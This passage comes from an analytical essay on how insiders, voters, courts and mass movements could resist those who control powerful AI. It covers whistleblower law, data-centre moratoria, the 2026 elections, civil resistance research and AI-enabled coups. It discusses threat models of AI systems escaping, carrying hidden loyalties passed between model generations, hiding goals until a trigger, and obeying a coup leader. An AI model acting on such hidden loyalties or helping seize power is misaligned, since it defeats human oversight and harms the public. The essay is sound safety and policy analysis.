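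The war continued for years after the Wisconsin bombing, which seems to have discouraged further violence by the movement's own members. The Wisconsin Historical Society writes that Fassnacht's death abruptly ended the violence between antiwar protesters and police, and that a calmer mood spread across the country. The timing fits this account, but American troops were already leaving Vietnam, which may also have calmed people.

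### What insiders and outsiders can lawfully do

Someone who works for the controller or one of its suppliers may know what the system is doing before anyone else. The controller also needs at least some of these insiders to do their jobs. An engineer who refuses to work on a dangerous feature will often achieve little alone, because a manager can give the task to someone else. Refusal matters more if the engineer has a rare skill, if the company's rules require the engineer's approval, or if colleagues also refuse.

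Reporting a danger can achieve more than refusing to work on it, but the right person to tell depends on whether the AI has gone rogue. If it has, its developer will usually want to know, and an employee who tells the right manager may be able to get it stopped within hours. If an obedient AI is doing harm that management wants, the employee may instead have to go to a regulator, testify to lawmakers or speak to a journalist.

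Outsiders can sue, publish research, organise their neighbours or run for office. They usually know less than insiders and take longer to have an effect, but the company can't fire them, and there are far more of them. In August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old who had killed himself sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. The company introduced parental controls the following month. The lawsuit probably sped this up, although OpenAI was also under wider public pressure. Like most changes that one outsider can achieve, the controls limited how people used ChatGPT but didn't shut it down.

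A departing researcher and a journalist together changed another of OpenAI's practices in 2024. The company had been asking departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left that spring, refused to sign and said he had expected to give up most of his family's wealth as a result. In May, the journalist Kelsey Piper described the agreements in Vox. Within a week, OpenAI said it would not take back anyone's shares and began releasing former employees from the promise.

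OpenAI gave up little by making the change, which mattered to current staff whom the company badly wanted to keep. The same publicity would not necessarily make a company withdraw its best-selling model. But the episode made later disclosures easier, because former employees could describe what they had seen without losing their shares.

### Legal protection for whistleblowers

The most specific American protection in force is California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026. It bars frontier developers from retaliating against certain employees who report a danger. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk. The report may go to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with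 the power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and keep anyone who uses it informed.

The law covers only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents. A salesperson who learned that a customer was using a model for something terrible might have to rely on more general laws, which mostly protect people who report lawbreaking. This leaves a gap, because much of what frightens people about AI is legal. In the European Union, general whistleblower rules were due to cover breaches of the AI Act from August 2026, but they also depend on someone having broken a rule.

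A federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would go further by stopping AI companies from retaliating against employees who tell the federal government about security lapses, according to MeriTalk. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 with support from both parties, and the planned sponsors of the House version included Ted Lieu, who later co-wrote the AI Kill Switch Act. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* says that companies' alleged use of restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements discourages employees from speaking up, much the same problem that Kokotajlo exposed. The bill was still in committee in June 2026, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*.

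Even a good whistleblower law mostly compensates employees after they have been punished. Someone fired for speaking up may wait years for a court to award back pay, and may have trouble finding work in an industry with only a handful of leading companies. The law can make speaking up less risky, but it can't make anyone act on the warning.

### One insider at a decisive moment

Individuals have so far seemed to make only a marginal difference, with some apparent exceptions. On September 26, 1983, Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer on duty at an early-warning centre, received an alert of incoming American missiles. He correctly judged that it was false and reported a malfunction. If he had passed the alert on as genuine, Soviet leaders would have had only minutes to decide whether to fire back. An employee who noticed an AI escaping, or who refused to help a small group use one to seize power,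 might be in a similar position.

Petrov mattered because his superiors were relying on him at that moment and had little time to ask anyone else. We can't know how much difference he made, since they might have doubted the alert too. An AI company rarely depends so heavily on one employee. If a manager can hand the work to a colleague the next morning, a refusal delays it by a day. That delay could still be valuable if a regulator or a court is ready to step in.

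In OpenAI's September 2026 incident, a training run continued for hours after the alert. One employee with the authority to stop the run at once, and the confidence to use it, could have prevented most of that delay. If the employee had needed approval from three executives, noticing the problem early would have helped much less.

An insider can also be wrong. Employees often see only part of a project, and something alarming in one team's logs may have an innocent explanation elsewhere. If any engineer could permanently shut down a system that hospitals relied on, one bad judgement or one bribe could do a lot of harm. A company can reduce this danger by letting one person pause a system but requiring several to delete it or start it again. An insider acting alone can then gain time, and pausing a system by mistake is usually safer than deleting or restarting it by mistake.

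Sabotage would waste this advantage, because it is generally a crime and a developer with backups could usually repair the damage. Leaking the weights would be even worse for someone who wanted the system stopped, because it would create copies that neither the insider nor the company could recall.

A single insider's warning would probably be most valuable in a secret government project, because nobody outside would otherwise know there was anything to resist. But an employee who told a newspaper about a classified project could go to prison. American intelligence employees can lawfully take an urgent concern to an inspector general, an official who investigates their agency, and through that office to the intelligence committees in Congress. The committees could question the agency's leaders and try to cut off the project's money, but they would first have to believe one employee over the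 agency.

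## Permits, laws and votes as means of resistance

People who live near a planned data centre can oppose it without secret documents or a job in the industry, by asking local officials to refuse the permits and voting out officials who grant them. American opponents have done both with growing success since 2024. But almost every permit is for a building that doesn't exist yet, so this opposition slows the growth of AI companies' computing capacity but mostly doesn't affect the models they already run.

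### Where a data centre needs consent

A company that wants to build a large data centre on farmland outside an American town usually has to ask the city council or county board to rezone the land, and perhaps to grant a special use permit, with public hearings on each. Officials then review the detailed plans for traffic, drainage and noise, according to *Data Center Zoning & Land Use Considerations*, a guide from AGC, a builders' trade association. The federal government has little say at this stage. States and localities typically decide where data centres can be built, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Data Center Energy Infrastructure*, though some power plants and pipelines need federal permits.

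The company also needs electricity. A utility must agree to supply it, the regional grid operator checks whether the power lines can carry the load, and state regulators oversee the terms. Governors appoint these regulators in many states, but voters elect them in Georgia. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) oversees transmission between states but leaves much else to the states. In October 2026 it rejected most of a plan by PJM, the largest American grid operator, to curtail power to big users that hadn't brought matching new generation. Howland (2026), in *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*, reports that FERC thought the plan intruded on state jurisdiction.

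A developer can avoid some of the wait for a grid connection by burning gas on site, but then it needs an air permit, usually from a state agency. *Newly Elected Governors Could Pause 41% of America’s Planned Data Centers*, an analysis by the project-tracking firm Cleanview, gives an example from Ashville, Ohio. About 82% of voters there rejected a deal with the developer EdgeConneX, but a state board will decide on the company's 800-megawatt gas plant. Decisions about water are usually more local. The town's water utility decides whether it can supply the cooling system, but a state agency may have to approve a new well.

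Officials can also refuse to give a developer a tax break, though this doesn't prohibit building. The Regulatory Review's *Jockeying for Control of AI Data Centers* reports that 38 states offer some tax incentive. Texas waives its 6.25% sales tax on qualifying equipment for developers that invest at least $200 million over five years and create at least 20 jobs (Saxena 2026, *NTIA Adviser Floats Data Center Guidance for States*). Epoch AI estimates that a site's servers and networks cost $26 billion per gigawatt, so the waiver would be worth about $1.6 billion per gigawatt if all of them qualified. A company that badly wanted the compute would probably build even without the waiver.

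A state can take some of these decisions away from a town. West Virginia bars counties and municipalities from limiting data centres "in any way". Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, did roughly the opposite in August 2026 by requiring new projects to get local approval, according to Scripps News' *Trump wants communities to embrace data centers, but opposition is growing* (2026). Equally large and well-organised groups of opponents may therefore have very different chances of success in different states.

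### What opponents have stopped

Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security company 10a Labs, publishes the best-known figures on opposition to data centers. These figures usually combine projects that opponents blocked with projects they only delayed. For example, the total in *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed* consists of $18 billion blocked and $46 billion delayed. WIRED's *New report indicates a growing public resistance to data centers* (2025) gives the number of blocked and delayed projects for that report and the next one.

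The newest count covers only projects that stopped outright. Relae, which also tracks data centres, found 16 in the third quarter of 2026, up from seven a year earlier (McLaren, 2026, *Data center cancellations double*). The planned investment in those 16 projects also happens to total $64 billion.

| Period | Stopped | Delayed | Planned investment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| May 2024–March 2025 | 6 projects | 10 projects | $18 billion stopped, $46 billion delayed |
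| Second quarter of 2025 | 8 projects | 9 projects | $98 billion in total |
| First quarter of 2026 | at least 75 in total, no split given | | about $130 billion in total |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 16 projects | not counted | $64 billion stopped |

The figures for early 2026 come from Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026*, which calls that quarter's total a record. It also found that the number of active opposition groups had more than doubled since the end of 2025, with groups in 49 states. The first report had found at least 142 groups in 24 states.

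Opponents may not have caused all of this. Developers were proposing far more data centres in 2026 than in 2024, so there was more to oppose. Many projects would also have been late without any opposition. *Nearly half of US data centers planned for 2026 are facing delays* (Sims, 2026) cites an estimate by the research firm Sightline Climate that 30% to 50% of the AI data centres due to open in the US that year would be delayed or cancelled, mainly for lack of power and electrical equipment. Developers might blame local opposition for such delays.

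A developer whose project is stopped can also apply again in another county, perhaps with a better offer. This could happen with any of the 16 stopped projects that Relae counted. Local governments formally refused seven of them and banned four through zoning, and developers withdrew the other five.

The 16 projects' compute is hard to estimate. If their $64 billion includes the chips, Epoch AI's figure of $38 billion per gigawatt implies about 1.7 gigawatts. If it covers only land, buildings and power equipment, the total could be more than five. Developers began building 8.4 gigawatts in the same quarter, 28% less than in the previous one, according to Cleanview's *Data Center Construction Just Slowed for the First Time* (2026). But October was then the second-biggest month on record, and by November 58 gigawatts were under construction, nearly as much as the 65 already operating.

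Local restrictions have also spread, though counts of them differ widely. McGuireWoods' *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, found more than 100 local governments with bans or restrictions in August. Truthout's *The GOP Wasn’t the Only Midterms Loser* (2026) reports more than 500 with moratoria or bans before the November elections. New restrictions adopted in those three months are unlikely to explain such a large difference, so the two counts probably use different definitions. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) notes that governments increasingly adopt restrictions before anyone has proposed a project, which makes it harder for developers to find a town without them.

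### States that paused construction

Maine's legislature passed the first statewide moratorium on data centres in April 2026. It would have stopped those of 20 megawatts or more until November 2027. Governor Janet Mills vetoed it because it made no exception for a project in a town that had struggled since its mill closed. She said she would otherwise have signed it.

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, imposed the first statewide moratorium on new data centres to take effect, by executive order, on July 14. The state will issue no environmental permits for up to a year to data centres that use 50 megawatts or more. Engadget's *New York enacts first US ban on data center construction* reports that the order doesn't affect projects that already have permits. New York was also a fairly easy place to do this because its data centre industry is small. *New York's Temporary Data Center Moratorium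 Could Mean Permanent Losses* (Getlen, 2026) puts the state's capacity at 205 megawatts, compared with more than 17,000 in Virginia.

Texas matters far more because developers plan to build 88 gigawatts of capacity there that they haven't started on. On August 3 Governor Greg Abbott, who had courted the industry a year before, froze new connections to the grid pending an audit. The state's environmental regulator stopped issuing permits to data centres in September and resumed on November 17. *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, by Nazzaro and Frazin, reports that the advocacy group Public Citizen found some permits were apparently still going out during the pause, after which the state shut down its automatic system.

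Reason's *Greg Abbott Once Called Texas the 'Epicenter' of AI* (2026) argues that the freeze was unnecessary. The grid operator had received requests for 474 gigawatts, more than five times the state's record demand, but many of these were speculative. The operator had already begun to ask applicants for a deposit, a customer and proof that they had the land. Similar rules at the utility company Exelon cut expected demand from data centres by 40%. This is a good argument if the concern is an overloaded grid, but it doesn't address objections to serious projects.

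### The November 2026 elections

Voters in 38 places decided at least 41 local measures on data centres, according to The National's *Democrats’ midterm gains put US data centre boom under pressure* (2026). All but one result favoured restrictions, by an average margin of 49 percentage points, the political scientist Barbara Trish writes in *Voters rejected AI data centers in dozens of communities* (2026). The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, a town of about 800 people where a project was already under way. FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) cites a separate tally of 44 successful restrictions, so the count depends on which measures are included.

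Some officials lost their jobs over data centres. In Piqua, Ohio, about 67% of voters backed a charter amendment aimed at Meta's planned 1.4-gigawatt campus, and voters also recalled the mayor and two other commissioners. Voters in Urbana, Ohio, recalled their mayor too. Cleanview estimates that the local votes directly affected only about 1.6 to 1.9 gigawatts, most of it in Piqua, but the recalls have probably made other mayors more cautious about data centres.

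Democrats also took five governorships from Republicans, including Texas, Georgia and Ohio, where the winners had promised pauses. Nine states, with 41% of the country's planned capacity, now have a governor or governor-elect who has promised or imposed a pause. Slade, Stockton and colleagues, in *The midterms’ biggest loser is a political lesson*, count at least 47 winning congressional candidates who supported a national moratorium. Their outlet, More Perfect Union, campaigns on the issue.

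It's less clear that data centres decided the big races. In an NBC exit poll, 23% of voters called them "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% a major factor. Trish warns that exit polls have methodological limits, and voters were also angry about the cost of living and the war in Iran. In Texas, Abbott had already announced a pause and still lost to Gina Hinojosa, who promised a stricter one, so the result is weak evidence of how voters judge pauses.

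The 41% also overstates what the new governors can stop. Most of them promised to pause approvals until new rules are ready, and Hinojosa will have to negotiate those rules with a Republican state senate. In *Democrats Are About To Run 77% Of America's Data Center Pipeline* (2026), the energy research firm Rystad Energy expects developers to build only 121 of the 300 gigawatts they have announced for 2027 to 2030. Only 16% of that expected capacity still needs approval. The firm estimates that a new Texas pause lasting until September 2027 would delay about 3 gigawatts. An analyst quoted in *AI data centre boom is set for upheaval*, by Doan, Ford and Eckhouse, considers 13 gigawatts in Texas immediately exposed, but exposed capacity may be delayed, moved or left alone.

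### How much delay this causes

The world's AI compute roughly tripled in 2025. Suppose it would triple again the next year, with developers adding two units for each one that existed at the start. If opponents block a tenth of the new capacity, compute grows to 2.8 times its starting level instead of 3.

The delay is the time that growth at the same rate needs to get from 2.8 to 3. In years, this is ln(3/2.8) ÷ ln 3, or about 0.063, which is 23 days. The same formula gives the delay for other shares:

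| Share of new capacity blocked | Stock at the end of the year | Delay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 2.8 | 23 days |
| 25% | 2.5 | 61 days |
| 50% | 2.0 | 135 days |
| 100% | 1.0 | 365 days |

The growth rate has only a modest effect on the delay. Even if compute grew by just 30% a year, blocking a tenth of the additions would delay it by only about 32 days.

Two other assumptions matter more, namely that a blocked project is gone for good and that developers are short of sites. Some blocked projects will reappear elsewhere. If developers are mainly short of chips, they will send the chips meant for a blocked site to another one, and the delay could be close to zero. In *What a Bluer Texas Means for Energy and Data Centers*, Zeitlin quotes Brandt Vermillion of the research firm Modo Energy, who thinks chip supply will be the bigger worry in Texas if the pause there spares permitted projects.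 An owner can also replace old chips with faster ones in a building that already has its permits. For these reasons, 23 days is probably too high an estimate of the delay from blocking a tenth in a single year.

Continued blocking would have a larger effect. If opponents blocked a tenth of the additions every year for five years, the world's stock would grow to about 172 times its original size instead of 243, a delay of roughly four months. Blocking would also affect a single developer more than the world as a whole. According to Cleanview, all of OpenAI's planned capacity is in states whose new governors backed a pause. A company that needed one enormous campus for its next training run might be delayed a year if that campus were blocked, even if the world's total hardly changed.

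Rystad Energy's forecast also suggests a delay of months. Rystad expects that the US would have about 170 gigawatts of data centres at the end of 2029, instead of 177, if the pauses lasted another year. Developers would be adding about 25 gigawatts a year by then, so the country would be three or four months behind, and most of the delayed capacity would open by the end of 2030. The forecast is only a rough check because it measures power rather than compute and includes ordinary data centres.

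A pause might also help companies that have already built data centres by making it harder for new competitors to catch up.

### Measures that could reach a running system

Permits occasionally matter after a site has opened, but officials are reluctant to close something that people use. xAI ran gas turbines at its Memphis site before it had an air permit, and in July 2025 the county granted a permit for 15 of them. In 2020 a federal judge ordered the Dakota Access oil pipeline to shut down while the government redid its environmental review, but an appeals court let it keep operating.

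National politicians have proposed broader measures. In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill, *To impose a moratorium on the construction of new data centers* (2026), which wouldn't affect a model running in an existing building.

Sanders's later bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, would go much further. The bill, which he introduced with Representative Greg Casar in September 2026, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The ban could cover models already in use, depending on how officials interpret the list of traits. Critics think it would, and Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) objects to the bill on that ground, though some supporters might want that result.

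The act isn't law and probably won't be soon, since Trump can veto it and Democrats would then need two-thirds of both houses to override him. In November Casar named a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI as a priority for the next Congress. That ban would restrict how developers use their models in research and might not affect ordinary customers' access.

California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI* (2026), the state alleges that the July attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. A lawsuit like this can affect a running system if a judge orders the company to change how it tests or operates its models. But it responds to harm that has already happened, and OpenAI can contest it for years. It would also do little against a rogue AI, because nobody can sue one.

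The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a set of voluntary commitments companies signed with Trump on September 29, 2026. *What's In A Name?* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, explains that "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later. An auditor could presumably examine the controls on models already in use, so the accord may affect running systems sooner than either the act or the lawsuit. But an auditor who finds a problem can only report it, and the government would still need separate emergency powers to force a shutdown.

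### Moving elsewhere

The most common objection to a moratorium is that developers will build elsewhere. Sid Jha, who runs the climate risk company Arbol, expects data centres to move to states with friendlier rules, and Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation fears they will move abroad. Both spoke to Higgins for *In New York, a data center moratorium sparks questions*. Candidates who supported moratoria lost in Oklahoma, Florida and Alabama, so developers still have places to build. An analyst cited by Doan and colleagues expects Texas projects without power or permits to go to "Louisiana, Oklahoma or nowhere".

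Moving a planned data center elsewhere satisfies some opponents but not others. Residents worried about noise and electricity bills have won if it is built in another state. People who fear what AI companies will do with the compute have gained only the time the move takes. If the site goes abroad, they may also have made later resistance harder, because American courts and regulators have less power over a building in another country, and the host government gains some power over it. A foreign site can still run its model for American users.

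### Federal override

Congress could also overrule the states. Legis1, summarising a Congressional Research Service report of September 2026, says that Congress could probably regulate data centres as part of interstate commerce and could remove state and local limits on building them. No court has tested this directly. Congress can't order state officials to approve projects, but it could override the laws they use to refuse them. The Telecommunications Act of 1996, which limited local zoning powers over mobile phone masts, is a partial precedent.

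The president can do less alone. The White House's *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025) told federal agencies to speed up their own permits, but MultiState points out that such orders don't override state power over land use, zoning or utilities. Congress seems unlikely to give the president that power, since dozens of its members want a national moratorium. But a government that regarded a project as a military necessity might not need it, because it could build on federal land, where local zoning generally doesn't bind it.

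### Are broad bans poor policy?

Castro told Higgins that the aim should be "to enable responsible development, not delay it". A moratorium defined in megawatts applies equally to a dangerous military model, a hospital's records and a weather forecast. A company can also still run whatever it likes in the buildings it already has. For someone mainly worried about what AI systems do, rules about testing, access and shutdown would address that concern much more directly.

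Opponents could answer that nobody has offered them a vote on those rules. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, told Nazzaro and Frazin that data centres represent voters' fear of losing their jobs to AI, as well as their anger about energy prices. A county board can't regulate how a model behaves, but it can refuse to permit a data centre, and a company that keeps losing sites has a reason to accept national rules in exchange for permission to build. So far the bargaining has mostly been about who pays for electricity. Virginia will require some large users to commit to 14 years of service and to post collateral of up to $1.5 million per megawatt, or $1.5 billion for a gigawatt site. Such rules wouldn't limit what a company does with its AI, though Rystad Energy thinks they could have a more lasting effect than the pauses, mainly by discouraging speculative projects.

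### Watching the critics

All these methods depend on people being willing to sign petitions, speak at hearings and put their names on lawsuits. The police have a legitimate reason to look for threats after attacks such as the shooting in Indianapolis, but they may also start monitoring lawful opponents. During the protests against the Dakota Access pipeline, the company behind it hired a security firm, TigerSwan, that spied on protesters and shared information with the police. The firm compared the movement to a jihadist insurgency in documents that The Intercept published in 2017.

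People who work for the county or need to renew a visa might stay away from a hearing if the police were collecting names. AI makes this kind of monitoring cheaper, because a model can read thousands of public comments and posts and pick out the organisers. A controller that used its own system this way could weaken opposition to its next data centre without banning protests.

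## Political resistance when the controller no longer needs people

A controller that watches its critics still depends on people. Staff do its work, police or soldiers protect it, and customers or taxpayers supply its money. If enough of them refuse to cooperate, it usually has to give way. AI could weaken this means of resistance more than any other, because a controller that can replace these people with machines has less reason to fear their refusal.

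### Why rulers need obedience

Gene Sharp, an American political scientist who studied nonviolent struggle, gave the best-known account of this dependence. He argued that rulers have no power of their own and depend on other people for all its sources: the belief that rulers ought to be obeyed, the number and skills of those who help, habit, money and property, and the ability to punish. Even punishment takes cooperation, since a ruler who wants to break a strike needs police willing to arrest the strikers.

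In March 1920, rebel troops occupied Berlin and proclaimed a new German government under Wolfgang Kapp. Workers began a general strike, many civil servants ignored Kapp's orders and the central bank refused to hand over money. Kapp gave up after four days, although nobody had defeated the troops in battle.

The theory works less well when a ruler doesn't need the people it mistreats. The Norwegian peace researcher Johan Galtung pointed out that a government that wants a minority off its land loses little if that minority stops working. The victims then have to win over people the government does need. If AI took over most jobs, most of the population could be in that minority's position.

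### How often mass resistance succeeds

In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), Chenoweth and Stephan compared 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that tried to bring down a government, expel an occupier or win independence. In the figures they first published, 53% of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, against 26% of the violent ones. (Chenoweth's website now carries a 2026 erratum to the book.) Chenoweth hadn't expected this, having studied terrorism and civil war and suspected that only violence had brought about major political change (Nicholasen, *The Lasting Power of Nonviolent Resistance*).

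Much of the difference probably comes from the size of the movement. More people will join if they don't have to kill anyone or expect to be killed, and a large movement is more likely to include the friends and relatives of soldiers and officials. Some of those soldiers and officials may then change sides. Ferdinand Marcos lost power in the Philippines in 1986 after four days of huge protests, but the defence minister and a senior general had already turned against him before the crowds came out to protect them.

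Chenoweth also noticed that no government in the data had survived a movement that drew 3.5% of the population at its peak. Robson's BBC article *The '3.5% rule'* (2019) popularised this as a threshold that had never failed. In the United States, 3.5% is about 12 million people. According to Harvard Kennedy School, Chenoweth's team estimates that between 2 and 4.8 million people joined the "No Kings" protests against President Trump on June 14, 2025, which is at most 1.4% of the population.

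The 3.5% rule has at least one clear exception. Chenoweth (2024), in *Questions, Answers, and Some Cautionary Updates Regarding the 3.5% Rule*, reports that over 6% of Bahrain's population took part in the uprising that began in 2011, and it still failed. The monarchy had recruited many of its police and soldiers abroad, and Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates sent forces to help. Few of the people with guns were among the protesters. This is probably the most instructive case in the data for someone worried about AI, because machines could give a ruler the same advantage without foreign recruits.

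Chenoweth calls the 3.5% rule a tendency and warns organisers against aiming for that number without building wider support. Most successful movements never reached it. A movement may also grow large because people can already see that the government is weak, in which case its size is partly a result of its good chances of success.

Success has become rarer as well. Chenoweth's *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance*, which extends the count to 628 campaigns through 2019, reports that nonviolent resistance has overtaken armed struggle as the usual approach. But fewer than 34% of nonviolent revolutions and only 8% of violent ones have succeeded since 2010, according to Chenoweth's findings as reported in Peace Magazine. One possible reason, which Chenoweth discusses in Los Angeles Review of Books' *Histories of Violence*, is "smart repression", in which a government targets selected people instead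 of attacking a crowd.

The encyclopedia article *3.5% rule* summarises a critique of the dataset by Alexei Anisin, who thinks it leaves out failed nonviolent uprisings and successful violent revolutions, and overlooks stone-throwing and car-burning in some campaigns it treats as nonviolent. Chenoweth and a colleague have since expanded and corrected the dataset. These objections could considerably change the gap in success between violent and nonviolent methods, but they do less to weaken the simpler idea that a ruler is in trouble when soldiers and officials stop obeying.

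### How AI could replace a ruler's supporters

A coup needs few active participants. Sixty troops deposed the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967, and ten soldiers carried out a coup in Ghana in 1981. Both coups succeeded because the rest of the army didn't step in. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could let a small group, or even one person, seize power without human soldiers, including in an established democracy.

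An institution's leader could replace staff with AI systems that are loyal only to that leader. At present, subordinates can refuse orders. In October 1973, President Nixon ordered the attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal, and both the attorney general and the deputy resigned instead. A third official carried out the order, but the resignations caused an uproar, and Nixon left office the following August. An AI system in their place might have sent the dismissal letter. An institution could acquire such a system without anyone planning a coup. In one of the paper's scenarios, an army in a hurry trains its robots to follow both the law and the head of state, without specifying which takes priority.

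An AI system could also have a hidden loyalty. Suppose a company's AI agents do most of its research, and its chief executive secretly tells them to make the next model loyal to the chief executive. That model helps to build the one after it and passes the loyalty on. Years later the army might buy a descendant that passes every test and behaves perfectly until the chief executive gives an order. Researchers have already trained models that hide a goal until a trigger appears. But Davidson and colleagues thought in 2025 that giving a major product a secret loyalty that guided everything it did would involve too many people to stay secret.

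The third danger is that a few people might have exclusive access to AI that is better than human experts at hacking, designing weapons or political strategy, while everyone else works with something much weaker. Davidson estimates a 40% chance that better software alone would bring three years' worth of progress, at recent rates, in the four months after AI fully automates AI research. In that case, a four-month lead would be very large.

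All three depend on AI much more capable than the systems of April 2025, when the paper appeared. The loyalty problems also depend on governments and armies putting AI into important posts, though they needn't do so everywhere. If ten soldiers can sometimes be enough, a plotter might need only a small automated force and a way to keep the rest of the army in its barracks.

### How many people have to keep quiet

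The more people a plot needs, the more likely it is that at least one will expose it or refuse to take part. Suppose each person independently has a 1% chance of doing so. The chance that all *n* of them cooperate is 0.99ⁿ, so the chance that at least one doesn't is 1 − 0.99ⁿ.

| People the plot needs | Chance that at least one refuses or exposes it |
| --- | --- |
| 5 | 5% |
| 20 | 18% |
| 69 | 50% |
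| 100 | 63% |
| 500 | 99% |

If AI did the work of 480 people in a plot of 500, the plotters' risk of someone refusing would fall from near certainty to less than one in five. To restore the original protection, each of the remaining 20 would need about a 21% chance of refusing.

In practice the participants' decisions are correlated, because they have the same superiors, hear the same news and watch one another. Davidson and colleagues note that coups often succeed by looking inevitable, since an officer who expects everyone else to go along has little to gain by refusing alone.

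Suppose there is a 90% chance that the plotters' story makes their plan look lawful or unstoppable, so that nobody refuses. In the other 10% of cases the story fails, and each person has a 10% chance of refusing. The average person's chance of refusing is still 1%, but the chance that at least one person refuses is now only about 10% for a group of 500 and about 9% for a group of 20. The extra 480 people add little because the result depends mostly on whether the same story convinces everyone.

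Plotters also choose whom to recruit. If screening cut each recruit's chance of refusing to 0.1%, and recruits decided independently, the chance that at least one of 500 would refuse would be only 39%. Many participants may not know what they are part of, like a clerk who books transport for an unexplained exercise.

Dependence between people's decisions can also help the resistance. One officer's public refusal may give others the courage to follow, so a single refusal can do more than the formula suggests. It may also have no effect if the plotters can quickly replace the officer. The formula gives only the chance that someone refuses, so it can't be read as the chance that the plot fails.

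AI copies are an extreme case of dependence because 500 copies of one model, given the same order and information, will mostly react alike. They therefore offer about as much protection as one participant. That would be disastrous if the model obeyed a coup leader, but if its developer had reliably trained it to refuse unlawful orders, all 500 might refuse together, which no human army could be expected to do.

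### Losing leverage without a coup

People could lose this kind of power even if nobody tried to take it from them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and governments serve people reasonably well partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. Economies and governments also depend on people's work, so they have to keep people fed, educated and fairly cooperative. Labour has received around 60% of US national output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of that output.

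The paper describes how competition could undo this arrangement. A company that replaces staff with cheaper AI can undercut one that doesn't. Investors then favor the first company, and young people stop training for jobs they expect to disappear, which makes further automation more attractive. Each employer is only trying to stay in business, but the result weakens resistance. A union has little to bargain with when the firm can run without its members, and consumers without wages can't do much with a boycott.

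Governments that get most of their revenue from oil are often less accountable to their citizens, because they don't depend on taxing them. A state that drew most of its revenue from a few AI companies could become less accountable for the same reason, and those companies could spend some of their profits lobbying to keep it that way.

Kulveit and colleagues think people might still be rich at first, through investments or government payments. But others could reduce that income, and people could no longer threaten to withhold anything in return. In the worst case, AI companies would outbid people for land and energy until some people couldn't afford necessities.

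People without jobs can still have political power. Pensioners can't strike, yet politicians court them because they vote. But their votes matter because officials count them honestly and soldiers accept the result. Their power therefore depends on whether people still hold those posts or, if AI systems hold them, on what those systems would do.

The theory also assumes that AI keeps improving and spreading. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) finds that several accounts of this type assume uninterrupted technological progress. A government could interrupt that progress by taxing automation or reserving certain jobs for people, and voters still have the power to demand this. Kulveit and colleagues answer that companies will use their growing wealth to prevent such measures, and that a country that slows down may fall behind one that doesn't. That seems plausible but hardly certain,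 given how many American data centre projects local voters have blocked.

### Whom a concentrated AI system still needs

In 2026 a large AI system still depends on people to supply its electricity, make its chips, repair its machines and protect its buildings. Some of these groups could stop it much faster than others by refusing to work.

Power workers could shut the system down fastest, since a data centre that loses grid power stops when its backup fuel runs out. Even at a site with its own gas plant, people have to maintain the turbines and the pipeline. A strike across the whole grid would also cut off homes and hospitals.

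Chipmakers could do a lot to hold back the next AI system but little to stop the present one. One company, TSMC, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, mainly in Taiwan, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. If engineers at both companies stopped work, developers couldn't expand their computing capacity for long, but chips already in data centres would keep running.

Repair crews fall somewhere in between. Meta reported in 2024 that a Llama 3 training run on about 16,000 chips stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, mostly because of faulty hardware. Software handled nearly all of the stoppages, and staff had to step in significantly only three times. About 220 stoppages involved a faulty chip or its memory, a yearly rate of about 9% of the chips. If every such fault permanently disabled one chip and none were replaced, roughly 62% would still work after five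 years. Cooling or power equipment would probably fail sooner, but a controller facing a repair strike would have some time to find other technicians.

Guards and police matter mainly when someone tries to enter or shut down a site. Cameras and drones do part of this work, and armies now use drones in very large numbers. People still maintain these machines and usually decide what they do.

Robots are a long way from replacing all these workers. About 4.7 million industrial robots were in use worldwide in 2024, compared with a human workforce of more than three billion, and most of them repeat a few movements in one place. Davidson and colleagues cite a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run and might cost less than $1 once factories make enough of them. That explains employers' interest, but a cheap robot is little use if it can't find and replace a leaking coolant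 pipe. They also say robots would need significant technical progress to match people at all tasks.

For now, a controller still needs people, but only a few. Texas gives its tax break to data centres that create as few as 20 jobs. Ten million Poles, about a third of the workforce, joined the Solidarity trade union after 1980, and together they could halt the whole economy. Most people have no such power over a data centre. They would have to persuade its technicians, or the soldiers and police who protect it, much as Galtung's minority has to work through others.

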